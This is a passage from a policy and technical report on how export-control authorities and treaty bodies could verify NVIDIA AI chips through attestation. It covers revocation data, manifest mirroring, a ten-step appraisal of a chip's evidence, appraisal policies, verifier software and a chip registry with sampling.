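A revocation query reveals more than a request for a manifest, because it contains the serial number of a certificate unique to one chip, while a manifest request names a driver or firmware version that thousands of chips may share. NVIDIA states in its privacy notice for the RIM Service that it collects IP addresses, each device's unique identity and the certificates that identify it. It deletes the data when it no longer needs them, but gives no fixed period. The 2026 license terms mention collecting each GPU's "unique identity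 key pair". NVIDIA presumably means the public key, since a chip that disclosed its private key would be useless for attestation.

Suppose BIS hears that an operator in Malaysia has resold some of its servers, and it checks 320 GPUs there in one afternoon. NVIDIA could see in its logs a burst of queries from BIS for chips it had sold to a particular customer. The operator would know about the check anyway, since it has to pass on the nonces, so the leak does little harm here. It does more harm if BIS is investigating NVIDIA's own sales, or if customs officers have seized chips and don't yet want the seller to know. A treaty body would have a further problem, because an American company would hold a record of every chip the body had examined, in every member state, and the US government might be able to demand that record.

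Other parties on the network may also see some queries, because the ConnectX-7 signing certificate gives an unencrypted web address for OCSP. A verifier should instead use the encrypted address that NVIDIA's documentation gives for the same service.

### Isolated networks and NVIDIA's own cache

NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the "local verifier" still calls the RIM and OCSP services. For some users on isolated networks, the revocation request has timed out and the check has failed.

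NVIDIA sells Trust Outpost, which stores manifests and revocation data on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for isolated systems and for organizations with strict rules on where data may go. A comparison published with NVIDIA's software update *Release/v2.3.0* rates it as the option with the least dependence on NVIDIA's cloud and the most operational complexity. Access requires an agreement with NVIDIA and, according to NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)*, a subscription and a service key. NVIDIA could therefore still cut off new data by ending the subscription.

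The 2026 terms require customers that serve cached data to others to publish how often they refresh it. If these terms applied to an authority, a dishonest operator could look up how long a revoked chip would keep passing verification.

Advice on running a cache is scarce. In *[Feature Request] Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, a developer complains that NVIDIA documents no caching strategy or recommended refresh interval for offline checks. The developer also asks who should control the cache, since whoever does could hide a revocation by continuing to serve old data. For export control, it is fairly clear that the authority should control it, because the operator would benefit from hiding a revocation and the chipmaker might too.

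### Building the authority's mirror

A mirror is a complete copy of the published material on the authority's own computers. It could work as follows:

1. **Fetch.** Every few hours, the mirror downloads the list of manifest names and retrieves every new manifest, including those for products the authority has no interest in. This hides which versions it cares about. The mirror also downloads older manifests again from time to time, to see whether NVIDIA has changed them.
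2. **Check signatures.** The mirror verifies each manifest up to a root certificate that the authority has already stored. NVIDIA's reply also contains a hash of the manifest, which catches a damaged download but not deliberate tampering, because an intruder could replace the hash as well.
3. **Archive.** The mirror saves the manifest, its certificates and their revocation status, and gets a signed timestamp from an independent service. If NVIDIA publishes a different file under an old name, the mirror keeps both versions and alerts an engineer.
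4. **Refresh revocation data.** Each day, the mirror asks for the status of every chip in the registry. NVIDIA can then see which chips the authority tracks but not which ones it is about to check.
5. **Supply the verifier.** The verifier reads only from the mirror. NVIDIA's software already permits this for manifests, since NVIDIA's *RIM Store* includes an option to load them from a local folder. NVIDIA's *Command Reference* has a setting for a different OCSP address.

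Timestamps are needed because the certificates that sign manifests expire. In Intel's sample result, the driver manifest's certificate lasts until December 2027 and the firmware manifest's until October 2027. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to update to a version with a valid certificate when a manifest's certificate has expired. That is sensible for an operator, but an authority defending a 2027 result in a 2029 appeal needs evidence about the original manifest. A timestamp from 2027 would show that NVIDIA had signed it while the certificate was still valid. Stored revocation answers need timestamps for the same reason; the certificate used to sign NVIDIA's sample answer, for example, expired on October 31, 2026.

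The daily refresh can't cover a chip until the mirror has the serial number of the chip's certificate, which normally comes from the chip's first report. A seized chip that is missing from the registry would need a new query, which NVIDIA would see. The authority could add that query to the next daily batch, where it would be one among 100,000. A complete revocation list from NVIDIA would make the query unnecessary.

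### How long to use stored revocation data

An authority has to decide how often to refresh its revocation data and how old the data may become before the verifier stops relying on them. These two settings have different effects. The table compares three policies for 100,000 chips, assuming that the authority checks each chip once every 30 days and that revocations and checks happen at random times.

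| Policy | Average delay before the verifier sees a revocation | Chance that a revoked chip passes its next check | Queries per day | How long checks can continue in an outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh every 24 hours, expire after 24 hours | 12 hours | 1.7% | 100,000 | Up to 24 hours |
| Refresh every 30 days, expire after 30 days | 15 days | 50% | About 3,300 | Up to 30 days |
| Refresh every 24 hours, expire after 30 days | 12 hours | 1.7% | 100,000 | 29 to 30 days |

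The average delay is half the refresh interval, since a revocation is equally likely to fall at any point within it. Dividing that delay by the 30 days between checks gives the chance that a revoked chip will pass its next check. If NVIDIA revoked the certificates of 60 chips, about 30 would pass their next check under the monthly refresh and about one under the daily refresh.

The third policy is the best of these. It catches revocations as quickly as the first, and a failure at NVIDIA would not stop inspections within a day. However, if NVIDIA or an attacker stopped the mirror from receiving updates, a revoked chip could keep passing for up to 30 days. The authority can limit this risk by recording the age of the revocation data in each attestation result. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* already has fields for a certificate's revocation status and for whether the OCSP nonce matched, so an age field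 would fit alongside them. A licensing officer could accept week-old data for a routine renewal but require fresh data before approving a large new shipment.

NVIDIA's software would need changes to support the third policy. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* keeps an answer for the user's chosen period or until the answer's next-update time, whichever comes first. If NVIDIA's answers last 24 hours, as in the sample, setting the cache to 30 days won't keep them any longer. The software also normally puts a nonce in each OCSP query to make sure the answer is new, and a stored answer can't contain a nonce chosen later. *Release/v2.3.0* added an option to turn the nonce off. The authority should use this option only with its own mirror, and its verifier should check the date on every answer.

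The mirror should check issuing certificates more often, because each one covers many chips. There are few of them, so it could query them every hour with little extra load and without identifying any single chip. After 30 days without new data, the authority should mark results for inquiry rather than fail the chips, since the operators did not cause the outage.

### Other chipmakers

Intel and AMD publish material that outsiders can use to verify their server processors. Intel does this through its DCAP system, and AMD runs a Key Distribution Service that issues a certificate for each EPYC processor and publishes revocation lists. A request to AMD for a certificate includes the processor's identifier, so it leaks much the same information as a query to NVIDIA. The server's owner can avoid the leak by storing the certificate and sending it with the evidence. These arrangements cover server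 processors, and an authority should not assume that either company's AI accelerators come with the same material.

The same caution applies to Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. Amazon publishes a root certificate for Nitro Enclaves, its isolated environments for sensitive programs, but that certificate is used to verify software on a server, not a Trainium chip. Google and Amazon also run most of their AI chips in their own data centers. An authority inspecting those chips would have to rely on certificates from the company under inspection, which would give it less assurance than NVIDIA's certificates do for a chip in someone else's data center. Under a treaty that covered both the United States and China, Huawei would have to publish everything required of NVIDIA.

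### The passport directory as a model

Border authorities have a similar problem with electronic passports. A passport's chip carries data that the issuing country has signed, and the border officer's system has to check the signature without contacting that country. *Access to CSCA and DS Certificates*, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, lists what the system needs: the country's root certificate, the certificates for the keys that sign individual passports, and revocation lists. ICAO runs a Public Key Directory through which countries share these files.

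Each border authority downloads the material and does its own checks, so the issuing country doesn't learn who has crossed which border. According to Airways' *ICAO launches new border verification system*, the directory holds no personal information about travelers. A chip directory could likewise hold certificates, manifests and revocation lists without recording who owns any chip or where it is.

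The directory also reduces the number of separate arrangements between countries. If 50 states each exchanged files with six chipmakers, they would need 300 connections, while a shared directory would require 56. Most countries still combine directory downloads with direct exchange, which gives them a second copy for comparison. ICAO also publishes a signed Master List of root certificates, which it describes as a complement to direct exchange. The July 15, 2026 version contains 579 certificates.

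Participants share the cost of the directory through fees, which ICAO's *PKD Fee Schedule 2026* (2026) sets under a memorandum on participation and cost sharing. The directory has also survived a change of contractor. In April 2026 the German company Bundesdruckerei handed it over to Netrust after ten years, according to Bundesdruckerei's *Ten years of safe travel worldwide* (2026). A treaty body could own a chip directory on the same terms and replace the contractor without the chipmakers' permission.

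The comparison with passports has limits. One certificate can sign many passports, while each AI chip has its own, so revocation lists for chips could grow much longer. A chip directory would also need new manifests with every release of firmware, which passports don't receive. The largest difference is that NVIDIA has less reason to take part. A country gains from publishing its certificates because it wants other countries to admit its citizens, but NVIDIA gains less from helping a regulator find its customers' violations. Even the passport directory contains certificates only from participants who actively upload them, so a chip directory would need binding duties to publish.

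### Duties to publish

A rule or treaty should first require the chipmaker to publish every root and issuing certificate, full revocation lists, and a manifest for every driver and firmware version that a covered chip can run. NVIDIA currently falls short. Its troubleshooting guide warns that a search for a manifest may fail because its confidential computing product, which protects data during processing, does not support the version in use. An operator could therefore be running an ordinary NVIDIA driver, and the regulator would have no manifest to check it against. The duty to publish should cover versions that customers use for any purpose, including old ones.

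The chipmaker should publish manifests before the software they describe. If the mirror refreshes daily, two days' notice would be enough to keep honest operators from failing verification because they updated promptly. A new generation of chips may need changes to the verifier itself, so several months' notice with sample evidence would be more realistic. Early publication carries little security risk because a hash does not reveal the firmware's contents. Urgent security fixes should be an exception. The chipmaker can't calculate the final hash until the fix is ready, so it should release the manifest and the fix together.

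The chipmaker's duty to keep archives should continue after it stops selling a chip, because AI chips can stay in use for years and appeals or prosecutions may take longer still. The chipmaker could keep every manifest available for a fixed period, perhaps ten years, after it stops supporting the chip, and re-sign old manifests before their certificates expire. It should never silently replace a published file. If it made a mistake, it could publish a correction under a new version number and leave the original in place.

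All authorities should be able to get the same files at the same time, without a paid license, account or audit clause. Public downloads would be the simplest way to achieve this. NVIDIA may reasonably want to protect its servers from excessive traffic, and a public mirror or shared directory would reduce the load. A chipmaker could still charge for software, support and its own verification service.

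The chipmaker's duty to keep supplying this data is the hardest to enforce. US sanctions might bar NVIDIA from serving a treaty member, and Chinese law might bar Huawei from doing so. A smaller chipmaker could go bankrupt and leave nobody to run its servers. The treaty could therefore require each chipmaker to deposit a copy of every file with the treaty body at publication, and to bind any company that buys its signing keys to the same duties. Members could then keep checking existing chips that run existing firmware. The authority could also keep its own list of chips it no longer trusts, and this list wouldn't need the chipmaker's signature. Depositing the private signing keys would be a mistake, because anyone who obtained them could certify fake chips.

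Some hardware offers another form of protection by accepting identity certificates from organizations other than the manufacturer. A specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center designs, describes this arrangement. An authority could check a chip once against the manufacturer's certificate chain, then issue its own certificate for later checks. NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 has spare slots for customers' certificate chains, but NVIDIA does not support outside certificates on the separate security chips in some of its switch systems (NVIDIA, 2026). A rule could require spare certificate slots on future AI chips, though each new certificate would still depend on the manufacturer having told the truth at the first check.

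## Appraising one chip's evidence, step by step

Once the authority has mirrored the published endorsements, it can appraise a chip in ten steps. It first needs evidence from the chip, which some AI chips can produce only if the operator changes how the server runs.

### Which chips can produce evidence

NVIDIA's *GPU Evidence* describes collection tools that work from the Hopper generation onward, so an authority would have to track A100s and older chips by other means, such as site visits. For Hopper chips, the operating mode also matters because NVIDIA first built GPU attestation for confidential computing mode, which operators have to turn on. In this mode, a GPU works with a protected virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the server's owner cannot read.

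Blackwell chips can also sign reports in ordinary operation. NVIDIA's Corelib library requests the evidence from the GPU's firmware through SPDM, a standard protocol for requesting identity information and measurements from hardware components. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, Fleet Intelligence depends on Corelib, which is probably why Fleet Intelligence does not attest Hopper chips. The table combines this information with the hardware list in NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* and the company's description of its Blackwell servers.

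| Chip | Ordinary operation | Confidential computing, one GPU | Confidential computing, several GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and older | No documented route | No documented route | No documented route |
| H100, H200 | No documented route | Yes | Yes, in Protected PCIe mode |
| B200, B300 | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to eight |
| RTX Pro 6000 (server edition) | Yes | Yes | Not listed |

The gap for H100s in ordinary operation is serious for export control. To get evidence from such a chip, the authority would have to ask the operator to switch modes. In the setup that NVIDIA supports, every GPU on the server must switch together and serve a single virtual machine, so checking one chip could interrupt work on eight. The server's main processor must also support protected virtual machines. NVIDIA lists two AMD and two Intel generations for this setup, but the Intel processors in its own DGX H100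 server are from an earlier, unlisted generation.

An authority could schedule these checks during maintenance, although advance notice gives a dishonest operator time to prepare. The authority could also ask NVIDIA to extend Corelib to Hopper. The H100 already has the signing keys, but NVIDIA has not said whether the chip's firmware could use them in ordinary operation.

On large servers, Protected PCIe mode covers eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them. NVIDIA says attestation now measures both the GPUs and the switches. The mode requires driver version 570 or later. Each GPU signs its own report, so the authority appraises each chip separately, even when the evidence arrives in one file. NVIDIA's format can also record the physical connections between GPUs and switches, which might help show that eight chips share a server.

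### The ten steps

NVIDIA's software records its findings about a chip as named facts called claims. For example, the claim `measres` is "success" if the measurements match the reference values and "fail" if they do not. The order of the steps matters because a verifier should check who signed a report before relying on anything in it.

1. **Issue a nonce.** The verifier generates 32 random bytes, the length NVIDIA's software requires, and records when it sent them and for which chip. If the software rejects the nonce's length, the authority has a bug in its own system.

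2. **Receive the report and certificate chain.** The file for each GPU contains the signed report, the chain and some unsigned fields, including the driver version and nonce. The operator can edit the unsigned fields, so the verifier should treat them only as labels. A timeout, an unreadable file or a "no GPU found" error usually indicates a fault, such as a driver that has not loaded. NVIDIA advises restarting the virtual machine and trying again. A stalling operator could produce the same errors, so the authority should set a deadline.

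3. **Validate the chain up to the stored root.** The verifier checks each certificate's signature and dates, and whether its holder has permission to issue the next one. NVIDIA's Python tool expects exactly five certificates from a GPU, and NVIDIA recommends reinstalling or changing the driver if the number is wrong. A chain that leads to an unknown root is more serious. It may mean that someone has forged an identity, but the authority should first check whether it lacks the root for a new product.

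4. **Check revocation.** A revoked chip certificate means that NVIDIA no longer vouches for the key. The operator may have done nothing wrong, since a thief could have stolen a factory signing key. A "certificate hold" is a suspension that the issuer can lift. NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy* describes default settings that accept only the status "good", with an option to allow holds. An "unknown" status or a missing answer usually points to stale data or a network fault.

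5. **Verify the report's signature and nonce.** The verifier uses the public key in the chip's attestation certificate and compares the signed nonce with its own record. It also checks that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report. A bad signature can come from corruption, tampering or a software bug, so one failure justifies a retry and repeated failures justify an investigation. A wrong nonce suggests that the operator sent an old report or mixed up two requests.

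6. **Read the driver and firmware versions.** These should come from the signed report. If they differ from the versions in the unsigned fields, the likeliest causes are an incomplete update or an edited file. An honest operator can correct the first by reinstalling the driver.

7. **Select the manifests and verify their signatures.** The verifier looks up one manifest for the driver and one for the VBIOS in the mirror. A missing manifest may mean that the mirror is out of date or that NVIDIA does not support the version for confidential computing. An expired signing certificate indicates stale data. If NVIDIA has revoked a manifest's certificate, the operator has to change versions. A bad signature on a manifest points to a problem in the mirror, and gives no reason to suspect the operator.

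8. **Compare the measurements index by index.** Each measurement has a numbered position, called an index. For every index *i* that a manifest marks as active, the chip's value *mᵢ* must belong to *Rᵢ*, the set of values the manifest allows there. The verifier should count a missing value as a mismatch. If both manifests claim the same index, NVIDIA has probably made a mistake. An ordinary mismatch can come from wrong settings, an unsupported version, altered software or an attack.

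9. **Apply the appraisal policy.** The verifier applies the authority's rules to all the claims. If no rule covers the evidence, the policy has a gap and a person should decide the case.

10. **Emit a result.** The verifier records the outcome, the reasons for it and the policy version, then signs the record. If the software crashes, it should report that it reached no result. NVIDIA's remote service returns an error code with an empty claim when it hits an error, and the authority's systems should never mistake an empty claim for a clean one.

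The verifier should check separately for developer mode at step 8. NVIDIA lists "devtools mode", a setting for debugging GPU software, as a possible cause of mismatches. An engineer may have left it on after a test. The claim `dbgstat` shows whether debugging is on, so the verifier can often identify this cause without asking the operator.

NVIDIA writes its troubleshooting advice for owners who want a working chip, so an authority should not adopt all of it. After a mismatch, NVIDIA tells users to reset the device, reload the driver and run the check again. These steps make sense for clearing a fault, but the reset could also remove altered firmware from the chip's memory. The authority should save the first report, and in serious cases inspect the machine, before asking for a reset.

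### One GPU, checked twice

Suppose an authority checks an H100 in confidential computing mode, and the chip passes. A month later the authority checks it again and finds one mismatch. The values below are invented, and the long ones are shortened.

| Item | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce sent by the authority | `7c1e…a904` | `e25b…3f18` |
| Chip identity (`ueid`) | `5129…7730` | `5129…7730` |
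| Chip's certificate chain | Valid, not revoked | Valid, not revoked |
| Report signature, nonce and firmware identifier | All correct | All correct |
| Driver version | 550.90.07 | 550.90.07 |
| VBIOS version | 96.00.9F.00.04 | 96.00.9F.00.04 |
| Both manifests | Valid signatures | Valid signatures |
| Reference value at index 14 | `4be1…02cd` | `4be1…02cd` |
| Chip's value at index 14 | `4be1…02cd` | `90d7…b16a` |
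| All other active indexes | Match | Match |
| Secure boot (`secboot`) | On | On |
| Debugging (`dbgstat`) | Disabled | Disabled |
| `measres` | Success | Fail |
| Outcome | Pass | Inquire |

In the second check, the identity, signature and nonce rule out an old report or a different chip. The versions have not changed and debugging is off, but something the chip measures at index 14 has changed.

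A failed attestation can have an innocent cause. NVIDIA warns in an advisory that some Hopper GPUs fail attestation after a memory repair. The repair, made during diagnostics, programs fuses in the chip to permanently switch off a faulty memory channel, which changes the chip's measurements. Drivers before 550.127.05, including 550.90.07, do not recognize this change as legitimate.

The authority should not close the case on the advisory alone, because an operator who had altered a chip could install an affected driver and blame a repair. The authority can ask for the repair record and tell the operator to install driver 550.127.05 or later. It then sends a new nonce and appraises the chip against the new driver's manifest. If the chip passes, the repair probably caused the mismatch. If the chip still fails, the advisory no longer explains the result, and the authority has grounds to inspect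 the chip in person.

This diagnosis depends on knowing which index failed. An older version of NVIDIA's claims format lists the mismatched indexes and the values found at each. The list of claims for version 3.0 includes neither, so the authority's verifier should record both itself.

### What a pass shows

A pass supports only the conclusion that, after the authority sent its nonce, someone used a key the chipmaker had certified to sign measurements that matched the chipmaker's approved values. The time between sending the nonce and receiving the reply limits how old the signature can be. The conclusion also depends on how recent the revocation data were.

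A pass does not establish where the chip is. An operator in Malaysia could forward the nonce to a chip in another country and return its reply, so location checks measure how long the response takes. The report also does not identify the owner, because a chip keeps the same key when a company sells it.

The report also doesn't describe the workload, so a chip could pass while training a model that a treaty prohibited. Operators could provide more information in confidential computing mode, where the main processor can sign evidence about the protected virtual machine. Intel's service combines that evidence with the GPU's. A treaty body could use the combined evidence to check that a chip was running an approved program, but only if operators agreed to use approved programs.

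Even the term "driver measurement" can mislead. In a forum thread titled *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes modifying part of NVIDIA's driver on a server and finding that the GPU still passed. A reply explains that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the kernel driver, the part that runs on the server's main processor. A regulator therefore should not treat a pass by the chip as a reason to trust what the driver reports about usage or location.

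### Writing the appraisal policy

The authority's policy should have at least three outcomes: pass, fail and inquire. With only two, the authority would have to treat the repaired H100 as either a clean chip or a violation. "Fail" should mean that the evidence breaks a known rule and a retry has not changed the result. "Inquire" suits evidence with several plausible explanations, and should also be the default for any case the policy does not cover.

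NVIDIA's tool can only pass or fail the evidence, because a custom policy must contain a rule called `nv_match` that is either true or false, according to NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation*. An authority that wants to send unclear cases to an inquiry can run the tool twice on the same evidence, once with a policy for passes and once with a policy for failures, and inquire when the evidence satisfies neither. A cleaner solution is to export NVIDIA's claims and apply the authority's rules in a separate program.

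Policy files need testing like any other code. NVIDIA's guide includes a sample policy meant to accept GPUs whose measurements match, but the sample refers to `measres` without comparing it to "success". In Rego, the language of these policies, every value except false counts as true, so the word "fail" would satisfy the rule. The sample would also accept an empty list of devices, because a condition on every device holds when there are none. Other parts of NVIDIA's software may catch these cases, but an authority that copied the sample into its own system could lose that protection. The authority should compare each claim with an exact value and check that the results cover as many chips as it asked about.

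Default policies carry a similar risk. Intel says its defaults generally test only whether the service can verify the evidence, so customers need their own policy to judge whether a device is trustworthy. The service also normally signs a result even when a device fails the customer's policy, and Intel tells customers to check which policies matched. A licensing officer who checked only the signature could accept a chip that had failed.

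#### Minimum versions and grace periods

The policy should set minimum versions for the driver and VBIOS, and raise them when the chipmaker fixes a serious flaw. NVIDIA announced that it would publish security bulletins only on GitHub starting October 1, 2026, including in a machine-readable format. The authority can use these bulletins to alert its staff automatically, but a person should decide whether a flaw affects attestation, because some flaws, such as a bug that crashes the driver, may not matter to a regulator.

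A program that compares driver versions as text would rank 550.113 as older than 550.90.12, although it is newer. VBIOS versions can contain hexadecimal digits, such as the "9F" in the worked example, so the program can't read every field as a decimal number. The policy also needs a separate minimum for each driver series, because a recent release in an old series may contain a fix that an early release in a newer series lacks.

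Operators need time to test updates on expensive machines, especially when an update cannot be reversed. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that Hopper servers with firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot return to version 1.7.1 or earlier. If NVIDIA released a fix on March 1, the policy could let the old version pass with a warning until April 30, send it to an inquiry during May, and fail it from June 1. If attackers were already using the flaw to forge evidence, two weeks would be more appropriate. The period should start when the operator can get both the update and its manifest.

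#### Unknown firmware

A version without a manifest should prompt an inquiry. The verifier first refreshes the mirror, because a new release may have reached the operator before it reached the authority. If the manifest is still missing, the authority asks the chipmaker whether it released that version. If it did, the chipmaker must supply the manifest. If the chipmaker does not recognize the version, the authority should preserve the evidence and consider an inspection. In either case, the operator could install a known version within, say, 14 days, so that the chip does not remain unverified while the authority and the chipmaker correspond.

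The authority may also learn of firmware that should never pass, such as firmware a chipmaker signed by mistake. A list of forbidden measurements would let the verifier reject that firmware even if a valid manifest still lists it as approved.

#### Export licensing and treaties

An export-control policy and a treaty policy could treat the same finding, such as old firmware, differently. An export authority mainly wants to know whether a licensed chip still exists and remains with its licensed user, so old firmware matters less to it unless it lets someone steal keys or forge reports. A treaty may depend on firmware that limits or records what a chip does, and its members may regard one another as adversaries.

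| Finding | Export licensing | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked chip certificate | Fail until the operator replaces the chip or shows it to an inspector | Inquire, because a chipmaker in a rival state could revoke certificates for political reasons |
| Debugging turned on | Inquire, and accept a credible account of testing | Fail unless the state declared the test in advance |
| Old firmware with no flaw that affects attestation | Pass with a warning | Fail after the grace period if the treaty depends on newer firmware |
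| Missing manifest | Inquire with the operator and chipmaker | Inquire with a deadline for the chipmaker's home state |
| Mismatch that remains after an update | Fail and inspect | Inquire, share the evidence and inspect jointly |
| Change to the policy | The authority decides and can act within days | Members agree and publish the change in advance |

A treaty policy should leave less to an official's judgment than an export office's policy does. Two states that apply the same treaty policy to the same evidence should reach the same result, or they will argue about the verifier instead of the chip. An export office can keep some discretion because it can ask a company for records and weigh its history.

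Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, distinguishes commercial, non-state and nation-state adversaries. Ansari argues for hardware that makes tampering evident, the standard used in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, over hardware that nobody can tamper with. This supports the treaty column's reliance on inquiries and joint inspections, since a government with a well-equipped laboratory might be able to extract a key. Ansari also finds that the mechanisms treaties need most, such as on-chip counters of computation, are among the least mature, so a treaty policy written now should not assume that a chip can report how much training it has done.

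### Choosing the software

An authority could start from any of three open-source projects or write a new verifier. For NVIDIA chips, the quickest starting point is NVIDIA's Attestation SDK, a C++ toolkit that succeeds an earlier set of Python tools. It supports GPUs with confidential computing mode on or off. Its Apache 2.0 license permits changes to the code but does not set the terms for using NVIDIA's online services. An authority should avoid building on the older Python verifier, because NVIDIA discourages running it on its own in production.

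Trustee belongs to the Confidential Containers project, which protects cloud programs from the owner of the server. It is mainly used to release passwords and keys to a program after checking the machine. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes its three services, one to handle requests, one to verify evidence and one to store reference values. Trustee also sorts results into four levels (affirming, warning, contraindicated and none), which suit a policy with more than two outcomes. An authority would not need the part that releases passwords and keys, but it would need to make sure that Trustee appraised GPU evidence on the authority's own computers instead of sending it to NVIDIA's remote service.

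NVIDIA warns that Trustee's setup file for version 0.21.0 downloads the program images labelled "latest", which do not match that version. An authority could therefore review one version of the code and unknowingly run another. To avoid this, it should use the exact identifiers NVIDIA supplies for the matching images.

Project Veraison provides components for building verifiers that handle devices from several manufacturers. Slides by Samuel Ortiz list it as one of the verifiers that can run behind Trustee. A treaty body might prefer Veraison if it expected to check chips from several countries. The body should test Veraison's support for each AI chip before committing to it, because it might have to write the code that reads NVIDIA's reports and manifests.

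Writing a new verifier would take the most work. SPDM and the manifest format have public specifications, but the meaning of much of an NVIDIA report is not publicly specified. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) attributes the difficulty of analyzing the system to this lack of specifications, NVIDIA's proprietary technology and the complexity of the design. NVIDIA's documentation can also lag behind its products. It describes one claim as confirming that a GPU is from the Ampere or Hopper generation, but a Blackwell chip passes the same check in Intel's sample. A programmer who followed the description literally would reject every Blackwell GPU.

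Independent work has so far gone further on collecting evidence than on appraising it. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* announces a Go library that collects reports from GPUs and switches but sends them to NVIDIA's service for verification.

#### What a second verifier catches

Past flaws in security software show why an authority would want two verifiers. In 2014 Apple fixed a bug in which one repeated line of code made its devices skip a signature check when connecting to websites. In 2022 Oracle fixed a flaw that made several versions of Java accept a blank elliptic-curve signature as valid for any message. NVIDIA's chips use elliptic-curve signatures, so a verifier that relied on one of those versions could have accepted a report that no chip had signed.

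A second verifier can catch a skipped check, a misread field or a badly written policy if it does not share the faulty code. If both verifiers had used the same version of Java, both could have accepted the blank signature. The team writing the second verifier should use a different programming language and cryptographic library, and work from the specifications before reading NVIDIA's code. Where the specifications leave out a detail, the team will have to consult that code and may copy NVIDIA's mistakes.

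The authority should also test both programs with evidence they should reject, because nearly all the reports it receives will be genuine. Engineers could change one bit in a report, blank out its signature, remove a measurement, supply last month's nonce, or substitute a manifest for another chip model. Both programs should reject every altered file, and for the right reason. A program that rejects a forged signature only because the file is too short might accept a forgery of the correct length. The authority should repeat these tests before each software update and whenever a chipmaker introduces a new generation of chips.

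## Running checks across a fleet: registry, caseload, staff and cost

A verifier can check only the evidence that operators send it, so it cannot detect a smuggled chip that never connects to the authority's service. To oversee a fleet, the authority also needs a list of the chips that should report, a schedule for checking them, rules for chips that fail to respond, and staff who can follow up in person. Staff will be the hardest of these to supply. An ordinary server can appraise a million chips a day, but unexplained results from even a small share of them could keep dozens of analysts busy.

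Without such a system, investigators learn of smuggling late. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrest on October 1, 2026 of the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user paperwork. In this and similar cases, investigators reconstructed the route months or years later from shipping and payment records.

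### The chip registry

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a basic registry. Each entry holds a unique identifier, the buyer's identity, and the site or country where the chip is deployed. An authority that uses attestation would also want the chip's model, server, operator and license number, the date it last passed a check, and a status such as "in transit", "active", "under repair" or "retired".

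The registry needs both the serial number on each chip's label, which appears on shipping papers and is used by inspectors, and the identity in the chip's certificate, which the verifier uses. The chipmaker can match the two because it installs each chip's key in the factory. An authority could require a list of these matches with each shipment and check it on a sample of new servers, with an auditor reading the labels while the chips respond to a random challenge (a nonce).

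BIS does not have this information today. Avellar and Grunewald explain that license applications and export filings give quantities and end users, but they record total shipments rather than what a data center currently holds. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs. Only a small group of pre-approved foreign data centers must keep them and report twice a year. BIS could extend that duty to other operators, and the record-keeping power in the Chip Security Act would support a full registry.

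The first buyer of a chip is often not its operator. NVIDIA sells some chips directly, but others pass through server makers, distributors and scattered small resellers. A registry built only from NVIDIA's sales records would soon be wrong, so each resale should require a transfer notice from both the buyer and the seller. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every foreign government and re-exporter would cooperate.

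A treaty registry would also need a reliable starting count. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest locating chips once, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring chip factories, and then keeping them under observation. They prefer this to searching for secret data centers, partly because developers can spread one training run across many sites. Their example of a modest site that could contribute to a banned run has 5,000 chips, so the registry would have to include smaller operators.

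Routine chip replacements should be manageable. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, operators of a million chips would replace about 4,500 a year, or 12 a day. Resales and moves between sites would add more changes to record, but operators could report most of these changes through an online form.

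Mobile phone networks already use a similar register. When a phone connects, the network checks its identity number against a list of stolen phones and can refuse service. But a stolen phone has to contact a network to make calls, whereas an AI chip can train models for years without contacting the authority. The authority therefore needs more than a blocklist, and has to look for chips that should have answered but did not.

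### Checking every chip or a sample

If a fraction *d* of an operator's chips are missing and the authority picks *n* chips at random, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

Suppose an operator has 10,000 registered chips and has secretly sold 100 of them. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the sold chips. If the operator has sold only ten, the chance falls to 26%, and the authority would need to check about 2,600 chips to reach 95%. Drawing a new sample of 300 each month would give it a 97% chance of finding a missing chip within a year.

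Sampling suits inspections, where every extra chip takes an inspector's time. Remote checks take so little effort that the authority should normally check every chip that can sign reports in ordinary operation, as Blackwell chips can. Checks on H100s may interrupt work, so the authority could check a random sample each month and all of them once or twice a year during maintenance.

The authority should vary the time of each check. If it always sent nonces at 3 a.m., an operator could load approved firmware shortly before and remove it afterward. Daily checks would alert the authority to a missing server while freight companies still had fresh records of where it went. Weekly checks would cost less but could give a smuggler several more days before the authority noticed.

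### Chips that do not answer

Many silent chips will have an innocent explanation, such as a power cut, a repair or a new firewall. BIS already has a category for inconclusive physical checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) explains that BIS rates an end-use check, in which officials visit a foreign buyer, "favorable" if the buyer is complying and "unfavorable" if there are signs of a violation. The check is "unverified" if the officer could not complete it, perhaps because the buyer refused access or nobody could find the goods. BIS staff must then add the company to an internal watch list and nominate it for the Unverified List, a public list of companies that BIS could not confirm as legitimate.

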